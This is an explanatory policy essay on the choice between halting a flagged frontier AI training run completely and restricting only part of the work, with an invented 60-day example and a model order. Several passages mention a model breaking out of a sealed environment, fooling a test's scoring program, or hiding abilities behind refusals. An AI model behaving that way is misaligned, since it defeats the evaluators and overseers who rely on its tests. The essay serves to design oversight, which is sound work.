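# Partial restrictions or a complete stop while a frontier AI training run is under review

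## What a flagged training run is and what can be restricted

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day. Its developer creates it in a training run, which uses a very large number of specialised chips for months. Tests during the run sometimes suggest that the model is acquiring a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks without human help. These early tests can be wrong, and checking them takes weeks. Until the check is over, an authority could stop all work on the model or forbid only some of it, such as releasing the model to the public.

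Few writers have addressed that choice directly. Drug regulators face a similar choice when a trial goes wrong, as do judges when they issue interim orders. Several AI companies faced it themselves in 2026, when they paused parts of their work. Anyone reasoning about training runs has to draw on these cases, and how well the cases apply depends on how developers make a model and what a halt would interrupt.

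### From pre-training to release

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text, code and images, and the model predicts what comes next, one fragment at a time. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so that the right answers would have been slightly more likely. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and anyone who obtains the file containing them can copy the model and, with enough chips, run it. Developers measure the computation used in pre-training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication.

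After pre-training, a model knows a lot about language and code but is unreliable at completing tasks. Reinforcement learning (RL) makes it more reliable. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. RL used to be a small part of training, but it now takes a much larger share of the computing power. Much of a model's skill at long computer tasks comes from RL, including skills that an attacker would want.

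Safety fine-tuning is further training, usually on a far smaller scale, meant to make the model behave in certain ways, such as refusing to help build a weapon or staying within the permissions its user gave it. The developer's staff and sometimes outside testers then evaluate the model, measuring what it can do and how it behaves. Evaluation requires inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs without changing its weights.

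Developers usually start using a model internally before they release it. Staff use it to write code, run experiments and produce training data for other models. Most leading developers release a model by selling access to it while keeping the weights on servers they control, so they can withdraw it later. If a developer publishes the weights, neither it nor any authority can recall the copies.

In practice, these stages overlap. Developers evaluate partly trained models throughout a run, mix safety fine-tuning with other RL, and give early versions to their staff while training continues. Several of these activities may be under way when a test flags the run, so an authority can choose which of them to restrict.

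Developers can pause a training run without losing it because they regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from which training can resume. They do this mainly to avoid losing the run when chips fail. The program that adjusts the weights keeps running averages of its recent adjustments, typically two for every weight. Developers save these too, along with the run's position in the training data and in the schedule that sets how large each adjustment should be. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, the weights alone take up two terabytes and the running averages several times that. The next adjustment depends only on these records and the remaining data, so a run reloaded after two months continues almost exactly as it would have the next morning. An RL run may resume a little less exactly, because some tasks rely on outside software that may have changed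 in the meantime.

A halt therefore delays the developer, leaves its chips idle or forces it to reassign them, and may reduce its lead over rivals who keep going. The developer keeps the work already done because the model's weights are still stored on disk. But this also means that a halt does not remove the hazard, since a thief who copies the weights has a working model.

### Triggers and provisional restrictions

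A trigger is an agreed finding, such as a dangerous capability, that obliges an authority to act. It comes from scrutinizing a training run, whereas the computing-power thresholds in laws and treaty proposals are a first filter for choosing which runs to scrutinize. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The EU's AI Act sets this threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the international proposals generally set it lower, in one case at 10²¹. In many of the reviewed proposals, evaluation results determine whether the developer may continue developing the model or deploy it.

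A flagged run is a training run in which preliminary evidence suggests that the model has crossed or will cross an agreed danger threshold. Scholefield and colleagues report that nobody yet knows how to build evaluations that are valid, reliable and comprehensive, and that changing the wording of a test prompt can shift a model's score significantly. They also relay an argument by a researcher named Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Since a flag comes from a pass, it rests on the less informative of the two results if Righetti is right, and the review still has to check whether the model is dangerous.

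A provisional restriction is a temporary order that applies while that check goes on. A complete stop is a provisional restriction that halts all training, evaluation and use of the flagged model. A partial restriction forbids some work on the flagged model and permits the rest. It can take several forms:

- A scaling freeze forbids adding computing power to the run beyond a set point.
- A release bar forbids deploying the model or sharing its weights.
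- A safety-only order permits safety evaluation and safety fine-tuning and nothing else.

An authority can combine these restrictions, and sometimes would have to, because a scaling freeze alone leaves the developer free to release the current model. Each restriction also has to cover every checkpoint of the run and every model the developer fine-tunes from one, or the developer could continue with an earlier copy. An order about one model does not automatically cover the developer's other models, and after a complete stop the developer may use the idle chips for a different run.

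Under the strict definition, a complete stop forbids evaluation as well, so the people checking the finding would have to work from logs and existing results. An authority that lets testers run the model only to check the finding is therefore imposing a partial restriction, though a severe one. Many people who call for a full pause probably have this severe partial restriction in mind.

An order's scope is what it forbids, and its duration is how long it lasts. The word "pause" doesn't clearly separate the two, but they vary independently. An authority could impose a complete stop for three days or bar release for a year. The hardest dispute about duration is over what happens when a check is inconclusive. In the review by Scholefield and colleagues, Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide affirmative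 evidence that it is safe. Neither position is specifically about temporary orders, but Righetti's assumption would let such an order lapse after an inconclusive check, while Miotti and Wasil's position would keep it in force. The question here is scope, so the example that follows fixes the duration.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has planned a run of 10²⁷ FLOP at a steady 10²⁵ FLOP a day, so the run reached the EU's threshold within its first day. Pre-training is over and RL has begun. With the run 60% complete, the developer tests the latest checkpoint in a preliminary cyber evaluation, in which the model makes ten attempts to break into a simulated company network without human help. The agreed trigger is success in a quarter of attempts, and the model succeeds in four.

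With only ten attempts, four successes are compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to about 74%, so the model may be above or below the threshold. The simulated network may also have been easier to break into than a real one, the model may have seen a similar exercise in training, or it may have fooled the scoring program without breaking in. Settling these points takes new test networks, outside testers and several hundred more attempts, so confirmation will take 60 days.

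Without any order, RL would continue for the first 40 of those 60 days and add 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Safety fine-tuning and the final tests would then take about two weeks, and on day 56 the developer would hand the weights to a cloud company that hosts the model and begin to sell access. Throughout this period, staff would use the current checkpoint to write code and produce training data for other models. The table compares this timetable with what would happen under each order. It assumes a scaling freeze at 6.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which leaves one day's worth of computing power for safety fine-tuning.

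| What the developer would do | Days after the flag | Complete stop | Safety-only order | Scaling freeze | Release bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue RL to the planned end | 1–40 | Forbidden | Forbidden | One day's worth at most | Permitted |
| Test the model for dangerous abilities | 1–60 | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Use the model for the company's own coding and research | 1–60 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
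| Train other models on its outputs | 1–60 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Carry out safety fine-tuning | 41–55 | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted within the same limit | Permitted |
| Hand over the weights and sell access | 56–60 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |

The orders differ in when they take effect and in what they forbid. A release bar changes nothing until day 56. If the check clears the model on day 60, the developer can release it the next day, five days late. After a complete stop, the developer still has 55 days of training and testing to do, so the release slips from day 56 to day 116. If the check confirms the danger, a complete stop will have kept the model as it was on the day of the flag, whereas under a release bar the model will be fully trained and the company's staff will have been using it for two months.

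### Who could issue the order

The example assumes an authority that could impose any of these orders on any leading developer, but no such authority currently exists. A developer can halt its own run, a government can act within its own territory as far as its laws allow, and the European Commission has some powers over models on the EU market. No treaty lets an international body issue a provisional restriction of any scope. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would come close to doing so. Above a threshold of computing power, auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and governance, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

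In the United States, the most recent commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), describes a single page in which the companies agree to adopt safety policies. They agree to monitor their models during training and after deployment, and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee oversee the controls. The accord is not a law and does not establish a common government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. None of these arrangements lets anyone outside the company halt a run. The administration met with the signatories on 3 December, and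 the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

An order that bound every leading developer would need China as well, and talks between the US and China have so far dealt with warnings and exchanges of views. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The American side also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major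 breakthrough. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement, which would not apply to training runs.

Even the incident channel is incomplete. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Reaching that threshold would prompt a telephone call, and an agreement on when to halt work in the other country's laboratories is much further off. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms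 control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The two presidents are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

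## The case for a complete stop

Most people who want to stop frontier AI training want a halt that lasts for years. Few of them have written about temporarily stopping a single flagged run, so applying their reasons to that case takes some care. They have four main reasons. A model may do harm before its developer releases it. It may also become more capable in ways that a partial restriction doesn't prevent. A simple order to stop everything is easier to obey and to check. And if the authority wrongly lets the work continue, the result may be impossible to undo.

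### Danger inside the company

A ban on releasing the model protects the public only from dangers that begin with release. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists three that can arise earlier: people inside the company may misuse the model, outsiders may steal it, and an autonomous system may take harmful actions.

This exposure can be long. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. In the invented example, a release bar changes nothing for 56 days, so six weeks of internal use would pass without any restriction.

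Developers may never release some models. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public deployment. Twenty people's expectations are weak evidence, but if that half is right, a ban on release would forbid something the developer had no plans to do.

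### Growth by other routes

A scaling freeze limits the computing power that goes into one model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI becomes more capable through both computing power and better algorithms, so if governments limit only one, developers can still advance through the other. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that wants a global halt.

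They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), also from MIRI, gives estimates from three to sixty. Over ten years, even the lowest rate would cut the requirement by a factor of about 59,000, so a long-lasting cap on computing power alone would fail. Over 60 days, the same rates would cut it by a factor of between 1.2 and 2. The scaling freeze in the example takes away 39 days of RL and leaves the developer one day's worth of computing power. Better algorithms might make that day worth two, so they matter little during a short order.

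Continued internal use would matter more if the flagged model could itself do AI research. Barnett warns that such models could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reports that developers increasingly rely on highly capable models for their own research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of release, because how a company uses its best current system shapes its future ones. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to train cheaper models on the outputs of a stronger one that they never release. A scaling freeze and a release bar both permit all these uses for the full 60 days.

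The flagged model may also improve without any change to its weights. Developers can run it for longer on each problem. Scher and colleagues also want reviewers to watch for new prompting methods that make an old model perform much better.

This is a good argument against relying on a scaling freeze, a release bar, or both. It is a weaker argument against a safety-only order, which already forbids internal research and training other models on the flagged model's outputs. The remaining risk under that order is that a developer passes off ordinary training as safety work.

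### A simple order

Scher and colleagues would rather limit training according to what the finished model can do, but they settle for a limit on computing power because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They add that a numerical limit prevents disputes over the meaning of qualitative language. As a precedent, they cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped US and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. They also think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for something dangerous.

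All of this applies fairly directly to temporary orders, although none of it is about them. Under a complete stop, any job that loads the flagged weights is a breach, so engineers don't have to decide whether a batch of fine-tuning counts as safety work, and inspectors don't have to judge whether the engineers decided honestly. Barnett notes that, in the extreme case, states that distrust every other form of monitoring could switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the power is off.

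Inspectors can see when a data centre is shut down, but a complete stop applies to only one model. The developer may use the idle chips for a different run, and inspectors would then have to find out which model is running on them. A complete stop is meant to make that check unnecessary, but it would do so only if the authority shut down the whole cluster, including work that no test had flagged.

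The MIRI draft would also allow an international technical body to make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and some of the exempted runs could exceed the draft's cap.

### Errors that nobody can reverse

If a complete stop turns out to have been unnecessary, the developer can resume from a checkpoint, having lost time and perhaps its lead. Failing to stop a run that should have been stopped may be irreversible. Barnett makes this case most fully, though he is writing about whether governments will still be able to restrain AI in future, not about interim orders. He lists fifteen developments that could end that ability and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. He rates five "almost impossible" to reverse, including the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, even before its release.

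Barnett argues for a complete stop because weights are easy to copy and deletion is hard to prove. Ordinary training puts copies of the model on many chips and saves many checkpoints. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and a developer that wanted to hide a copy could do so more easily than any outside thief. Nobody has a method for proving to another government that no copy survives. Training such a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it, so containing it would mean watching small clusters as well as large ones. Barnett adds that there is no clear point of no return. Governments may learn where the threshold was only after a developer has crossed it, so he recommends acting early.

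How much this supports a complete stop depends on whether the model has already crossed the agreed threshold when it is flagged. If the model in the example is still below the threshold and would cross it during the remaining 40 days of RL, stopping that day prevents the dangerous weights from existing, which a release bar cannot do. A safety-only order would also end the RL. If the model has already crossed, the dangerous weights are stored in several places, and a stop prevents only their use and further gains in capability. Whether they stay contained depends on the company's security. The argument therefore works best for stopping a run well before the model becomes dangerous, which is why Barnett and his colleagues prefer a standing cap to a trigger.

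The strength of the irreversibility argument also depends on the danger. Barnett uses "catastrophically dangerous" to mean models that could cause catastrophic harm, substantially help to build one that could, or become either after modification. A model that breaks into a simulated company network in a quarter of its attempts could do serious damage without meeting that definition, and companies can repair their networks after a break-in. The argument would be much stronger if the trigger were the ability to automate AI research.

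### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues have drafted a complete agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than developers used for some well-known models of 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors before they began, and the agreement's technical body could monitor them. Smaller runs would need no permission. States would move any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. They would also restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI and into more efficient AI chips.

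People could keep using existing models, and research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would continue. The halt might last for decades. The proposal is to lift it once there are strong controls on misuse and researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, which involve getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

Scher and colleagues consider milder measures and reject them as a final policy. They argue that licensing would not help because regulators don't know how to align advanced AI any better than developers do. Waiting for clearer signs of danger would not help either, in their view, because the signs are unreliable, chips would spread and become harder to track in the meantime, and once a dangerous model had been trained, governments would have to police inference as well as training. They base their position on the size of the risk,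 writing that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and that societies take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

Yet they also set out a staged route, because they see no political will for the full agreement and past arms control agreements grew in stages. The route begins with a joint US–Chinese declaration and some information sharing, followed by secure channels and advance notice of large training runs, then trials of chip verification, and only then the ban. The appendix describing these stages calls them "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation", although elsewhere they say they propose staging. These statements are compatible if the stages are only a way of reaching the ban. By the same logic, someone who shares their view could welcome a bar on release this year as a first step and still consider it an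 inadequate response to a flagged run.

If the agreement had been in force from the start of the run in the 60-day example, the run would have reached the cap in less than two and a half hours. The developer would have had to stop then, regardless of any test results, so the flagged model would never have existed.

If the agreement instead took effect on the day of the flag, the run would probably fall under a separate limit for models that predate the agreement. That limit allows no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training, which this run uses in about 14 minutes. RL would end, and the developer could do almost no safety fine-tuning without an exemption. But the article on training would not stop the staff from using the model or the company from selling access to it. For a model that already exists, the ban works like a very tight scaling freeze. The paper proposing the agreement justifies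 the continued use of existing models by citing the abilities of those available in August 2025, and it acknowledges that controlling the use of a dangerous model would take more invasive measures than the draft agreement contains.

For runs below the cap, the draft lets the technical body pause training if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", until the body considers it safe to continue. If the example run used 10²³ FLOP, four successes in ten attempts could well count as worrisome, and RL would then stop on the day of the flag. The body could demand the checkpoint, test it in its own facilities and keep the pause in force if the results were inconclusive. Either the United States or China could veto the pause. This is a partial restriction because it halts training during evaluation, although the draft's writers want frontier training banned outright.

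An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), came closer to a complete stop. It also set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, but would have required states to ban developing, possessing or using systems above it. States would also have rehearsed emergency plans for halting a run just before or just after it crossed the limit. A separate clause banned human-level AI, superintelligence and other highly dangerous systems regardless of the computing power used, so a model below the limit could also have been banned on evidence of a dangerous ability. If states only suspected such a danger, they would have had to report it to the UN Security Council and investigate credible threats, but the draft doesn't say whether the work must stop in the meantime.

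### The conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues would let large runs go ahead under supervision. Public AI safety institutes would evaluate each model during development, at intervals the institutes approve and with access to the model's inner workings. If the institutes determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the treaty's signatories would have to ensure that its developer paused development. The rule would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it would not exempt an international research laboratory.

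On day 0 of the example, the institutes have results from ten attempts but have not made a determination, so on a literal reading the duty to pause has not arisen. Without a pause, RL would finish on day 40, and the company could begin selling access on day 56, four days before the check ends. But Scholefield and colleagues also write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, and four successes in ten attempts would not convince them. If development may continue only while the institutes are convinced, the pause must begin on day 0.

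The proposal doesn't choose between these readings, and the 60-day problem arises entirely from the difference between them. The institutes could ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is below a set level, but the proposal doesn't specify what happens to the run while they wait for it. It also doesn't define "development", so the institutes would have to decide whether a pause covers the developer's internal use of the model.

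Neither proposal settles what to do about a frontier run when the evidence is preliminary. The MIRI agreement is a standing ban that applies however safe the model looks, and the conditional treaty requires a finding that the authority in the example doesn't yet have.

### Checking a model that nobody may run

The main objection to a complete stop is that it bars everyone from running the model, so nobody can find out whether the alarm was justified. Neither proposal discusses this difficulty, because neither was written for a temporary stop.

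Without running anything, investigators could use the logs, the training data and human experts to settle some doubts about the test, such as whether the model fooled the scoring program. But they would still have only ten attempts. Even if all four successes turned out to be tricks, making ten failures, the true success rate could be as high as 31% by the usual 95% standard, still above the 25% trigger. With 400 new attempts and the same 40% success rate, the range would narrow to between about 35% and 45%, which is entirely above the trigger.

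The lack of test evidence matters most on day 60, when the order is due to expire. If the authority has to prove danger to extend the order, it lapses with the question almost as open as at the start, and the developer resumes the run. If the developer has to prove safety before resuming, the order forbids the tests that might provide that proof, and a 60-day stop can go on indefinitely. That may suit someone who wants a halt lasting decades, but it defeats the purpose of an order meant to allow time for a check.

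The obvious remedy is to stop the developer's work and give a stored checkpoint to outside evaluators. Both proposals would allow this. Under the MIRI draft, officials could test models at the technical body's facilities or in monitored data centres. Scholefield and colleagues would give public institutes access that can include the weights and fine-tuning. Under either arrangement, evaluators could make the several hundred attempts that the check needs. The stop would also end most of the exposure inside the company, because the developer's staff would no longer be using the model.

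Outside testing also has weaknesses. Scholefield and colleagues report that some developers claim to get better performance out of their own models than outsiders can, so outside testers working alone might wrongly clear a dangerous model. The developer's engineers could advise them, but the company has an interest in a reassuring result. Sending the weights to another site creates another copy to guard, which is a reason to test at the developer's data centre. National institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, in which case other governments would have to accept their results.

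Testing a stored checkpoint can show only what the model can do now. If the run was flagged because the model is expected to cross the threshold later, testers could compare older checkpoints and project the trend, but nobody can reliably predict what another 40 days of RL would add. The only direct way to find out is to continue the training.

Outside evaluation therefore answers the objection when the question is whether the model is already dangerous, but the stop is then no longer complete, because testers are running the model.

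## The case for restricting only part of the work

An authority that lets testers run the flagged model has already chosen a partial restriction and has to decide what else to permit. It could forbid further training, forbid release, allow only safety work, or cut the model off from tools and the internet. Each option leaves some risks unaddressed, so an authority would probably combine them.

### Two kinds of scaling freeze

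The effect of a scaling freeze depends on where the authority sets the limit on computing power. Under a strict freeze, the limit is the amount already used, so the developer may keep testing and using the current model but may not adjust its weights any further. Under a looser freeze, the limit is the amount the developer had already committed to the run, so the developer may finish the planned training but may not extend it, for instance by adding a second round of reinforcement learning because the first went well.

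In the 60-day example, the strict freeze stops RL on the day of the flag, at 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The loose freeze lets RL continue for 40 days to the planned 10²⁷ FLOP, by which time the model may be well past the threshold. The loose freeze makes sense only if the authority is worried about what a much longer run would produce.

The strict freeze also forbids safety fine-tuning, because that adjusts the weights too. The freeze in the earlier table allowed one more day's worth of computing power so that safety fine-tuning could go ahead. But with RL over, the developer could immediately begin the two weeks of safety fine-tuning and final tests and sell access 40 days early, from day 16. Under the strict freeze, it could release the model immediately, without any safety fine-tuning. A scaling freeze can therefore bring the release forward unless it also bars release.

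For the loose freeze, the authority needs a figure for the commitment that the developer can't revise after the flag. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate a run's total training computation before pre-training starts and, if it will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, to notify the Commission within two weeks. An authority could use the notified figure as the ceiling. However, the guidelines allow estimates to be off by up to 30%. In the example, an error of that size would be 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 30 days of RL, so an authority would need something more exact, such as daily records of chip use.

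The guidelines count computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including the generation of private training data that the developer later discards. They don't count computation spent on evaluation, so a freeze that copied these rules would let testers run as many tests as they needed. They also exclude experiments that only teach researchers something, such as a more efficient training method.

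### The release bar

A release bar does not restrict RL or internal use, so in the example it has no effect until day 56. The order has to define deployment, and the European Commission's list of ways to place a model on the EU market could serve as a draft. The list includes a software interface, a download, a cloud service, a copy on a customer's own machines, a chatbot and a mobile app. It also includes internal use that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights. A release bar using this definition would stop the developer from running its customer support on the flagged model. It is less clear whether it would stop staff from using the model to write code for a commercial product.

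The order also has to define the model. The guidelines treat everything a developer makes from one large pre-training run as the same model. An order that adopted this definition would cover every checkpoint and every fine-tuned version, but it might not cover a smaller model that had its own pre-training run and was later trained on the flagged model's outputs. In the example, the developer would have 55 days to train such a model and could then sell it, so the order should mention these models.

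### The safety-only order

Under a safety-only order, RL and ordinary internal use stop on the day of the flag, and the developer can spend the 60 days testing and fine-tuning the existing checkpoint. If the model passes the check, the developer can release that version on day 61 or resume RL and release the full model on day 116. Resuming RL would probably mean repeating much of the fine-tuning, because another 40 days of RL would change the model's behaviour.

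The order should limit the computing power used for fine-tuning, to keep ordinary training from passing as safety work. It should also require testers to keep working on the checkpoint from the day the run is flagged. O'Brien, Ee and Williams point out in *Deployment corrections* (2023) that fine-tuning on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying ability. A model that has learned to refuse to attack networks may score low on the cyber evaluation and still be able to attack them for someone who gets past the refusal.

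### Cutting off tools and the internet

A language model acts on other computers through tools, which are programs that run code, open web pages or send requests to other software on the model's instructions. An order could forbid connecting the flagged model to any tool without restricting training or other uses. OpenAI included tool use in the restrictions it placed on its own models in 2026.

Taken literally, a ban on tools would stop far more than an authority intends. The model has to run code during RL on computer tasks and break into a simulated network during the cyber evaluation. A workable order would therefore permit tools inside a sealed environment (a set of machines with no outside connection) and forbid tools that reach beyond it. In the example, RL and testing could continue. Staff could no longer let the model work directly in the company's code or browse the web, but they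 could ask it for a program and copy the answer by hand. The suspected ability is breaking into networks without human help, so having a person read each output before using it would remove much of the danger, provided staff in a hurry don't paste in code they haven't read.

Cutting the model off from outside tools addresses the suspected danger from the first day and barely slows the training run. But the model may be good at breaking out of this isolation, and the restriction is least reliable when the concern that prompted the review is correct. It also does little about dangerous text, such as instructions for making a weapon, and would be hard to enforce after release because customers could connect the model to their own tools.

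The table compares the restrictions, assuming that the check clears the model on day 60.

| Restriction | First day with any effect | Training computation by day 60 | Earliest possible release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training steps | 1 | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | At once, without safety fine-tuning |
| Freeze with one day's allowance | 1 | 6.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Day 16 |
| No growth beyond the commitment | 41, if at all | 10²⁷ FLOP | Day 56 |
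| Release bar | 56 | 10²⁷ FLOP | Day 61 |
| Safety-only order | 1 | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP plus fine-tuning | Day 61, or day 116 with the remaining RL |
| No tools outside a sealed environment | 1 | 10²⁷ FLOP | Day 56, as a text-only service |

### Combining restrictions

O'Brien, Ee and Williams wrote their paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, about six months after GPT-4's release. They wanted companies to be able to respond proportionately when a model already on sale turned out to be dangerous. In their mildest options, a company blocks some users or admits only those on an approved list. It can also limit the number of prompts, users or applications. Other options reduce what the model can do, for instance by filtering its outputs or stopping it from setting itself new goals. A company can also restrict what people use the model for and which tools it can access.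 The last group is shutdown, which ranges from withdrawing the model from sale to cutting the power or destroying the model and its associated systems. This group also includes a moratorium until independent reviewers approve the model's return.

Companies can combine these options. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the choice with two invented incidents. In the first, a company raises its limit on prompts per hour, and users build autonomous agents that run a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services. In the second, attackers use a rival's leaked model to get past a company's filters and obtain, among other things, a process for developing airborne rabies. The company considers keeping access open for trusted customers and testers but withdraws the model completely, because the attackers could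 hijack the trusted accounts. Cutting off the flagged model's tools could fail in the same way if the model really can break into networks, because it could get round the restriction.

The IAPS scheme applies only to models that customers reach through an interface the developer controls. None of its options limits training, and most of its limits on users are irrelevant to a model that has no customers yet. An order on a flagged run could still borrow its approved list (for evaluators), its limits on tools and its moratorium pending independent review. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that some restrictions should take effect automatically, because a failure may spread quickly or a company might hesitate to keep its commitments, while people make the other decisions.

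### A model order

The following order for the example combines a strict freeze, a release bar and a tool cut-off. The numbers are illustrative.

1. This order covers the flagged model, every checkpoint of its run and every version fine-tuned from one. It lasts 60 days.
2. The developer may not train the model further or train other models on its outputs. It may carry out safety fine-tuning with no more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total.
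3. The developer may not give anyone outside the company access to the model or its weights, except evaluators whom the authority has approved.
4. The developer may not connect the model to any tool or network outside a sealed environment.
5. Evaluation may continue without limit inside sealed environments. Staff may use the model for other work through a text interface, and a person must review each output before using it.
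6. Every week the developer reports the computing power used, the test results and the location of every copy of the weights. Within 24 hours it reports any attempt by the model to reach an outside network and any sign of unauthorised copying.
7. Approved evaluators make 100 new attempts at the cyber test by day 20 and another 100 every ten days after that, on the latest checkpoint, without safety fine-tuning. If 16 or fewer succeed, training may resume. If 35 or more succeed, only approved evaluators may run the model, and all training stops.
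8. An incident under paragraph 6 or a missing report has the same effect as 35 successes until the authority has investigated.
9. On day 60 the order ends if the latest result is 16 or fewer. If it is between 17 and 34, paragraph 3 alone continues for 30 days. If it is 35 or more, all restrictions continue until the authority makes a final decision.

The figures 16 and 35 are based on the agreed trigger of success in a quarter of attempts. At the usual 95% confidence level, 16 successes in 100 attempts indicate a true success rate below 25%, and 35 indicate a rate above it. If the model's true rate is 40%, as the first ten attempts suggested, there is about an 87% chance that the first new test will lead to a tighter order on day 20. If the true rate is 10%, there is about a 98% chance that training will be allowed to resume. RL would then run from day 21 to day 60 and the release would come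 on day 76, a delay of 20 days instead of the 60 under a complete stop. Repeated testing makes an extreme result more likely to occur by chance, so a statistician would probably set somewhat stricter figures.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies how states might loosen a standing cap on computing power. That is a different problem, but two of its difficulties also arise here. First, the condition for loosening should reflect the real risk, and everyone should be able to verify that the developer has met it, but these aims often conflict. A count of successful attacks is easy to verify, but it reflects the real danger only as far as the simulated network resembles real ones. Second, Finke expects companies with money at stake to try to meet the condition regardless of its purpose. Under paragraph 7, evaluators therefore test the model without safety fine-tuning,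 because fine-tuning might reduce the number of successful attacks without removing the model's ability to carry them out.

A third problem is that developers who know when a limit will expire can use the wait to prepare for faster work afterwards. A developer under the model order could spend 60 days writing new RL tasks and reserving chips, then train faster than it had planned before the flag. The authority could prevent this by limiting the daily rate of training for a few weeks after the order ends.

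### Why choose a partial order

An authority can tailor a partial order to the suspected danger. O'Brien and colleagues recommend filtering outputs where a model might reveal designs for biological or chemical weapons, and limiting the rate of use where the concern is the volume of misinformation. Similarly, if the test of a flagged run had shown an ability to automate AI research, the authority would need to forbid the internal use that paragraph 5 permits. If it had shown knowledge of pathogens, which staff could question the model would matter more than whether the model could browse the web. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes similar distinctions when it suspends only part of a drug trial.

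How well a narrow order fits the danger depends on how accurately the authority has identified that danger. Reinforcement learning on long computer tasks improves many abilities together, and testing one of them gives little information about the rest. An authority that suspects several dangers, or doesn't know which to suspect, has less reason to choose a narrow order.

Another argument for partial restrictions is that they let useful work continue, but this argument is weaker for a model in training than for one on sale. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break customers' applications and send them to competitors, and that in some industries it could lead to deaths. Stopping a model that nobody outside the company uses causes none of that disruption. O'Brien and colleagues cite two models that companies withdrew before many other products depended on them, Microsoft's Tay 16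 hours after launch and Meta's Galactica after three days. By that reasoning, a complete stop is least disruptive before release. It could still do considerable harm, mainly to the developer, and the difference between a 20-day and a 60-day delay would matter to a company with a close rival.

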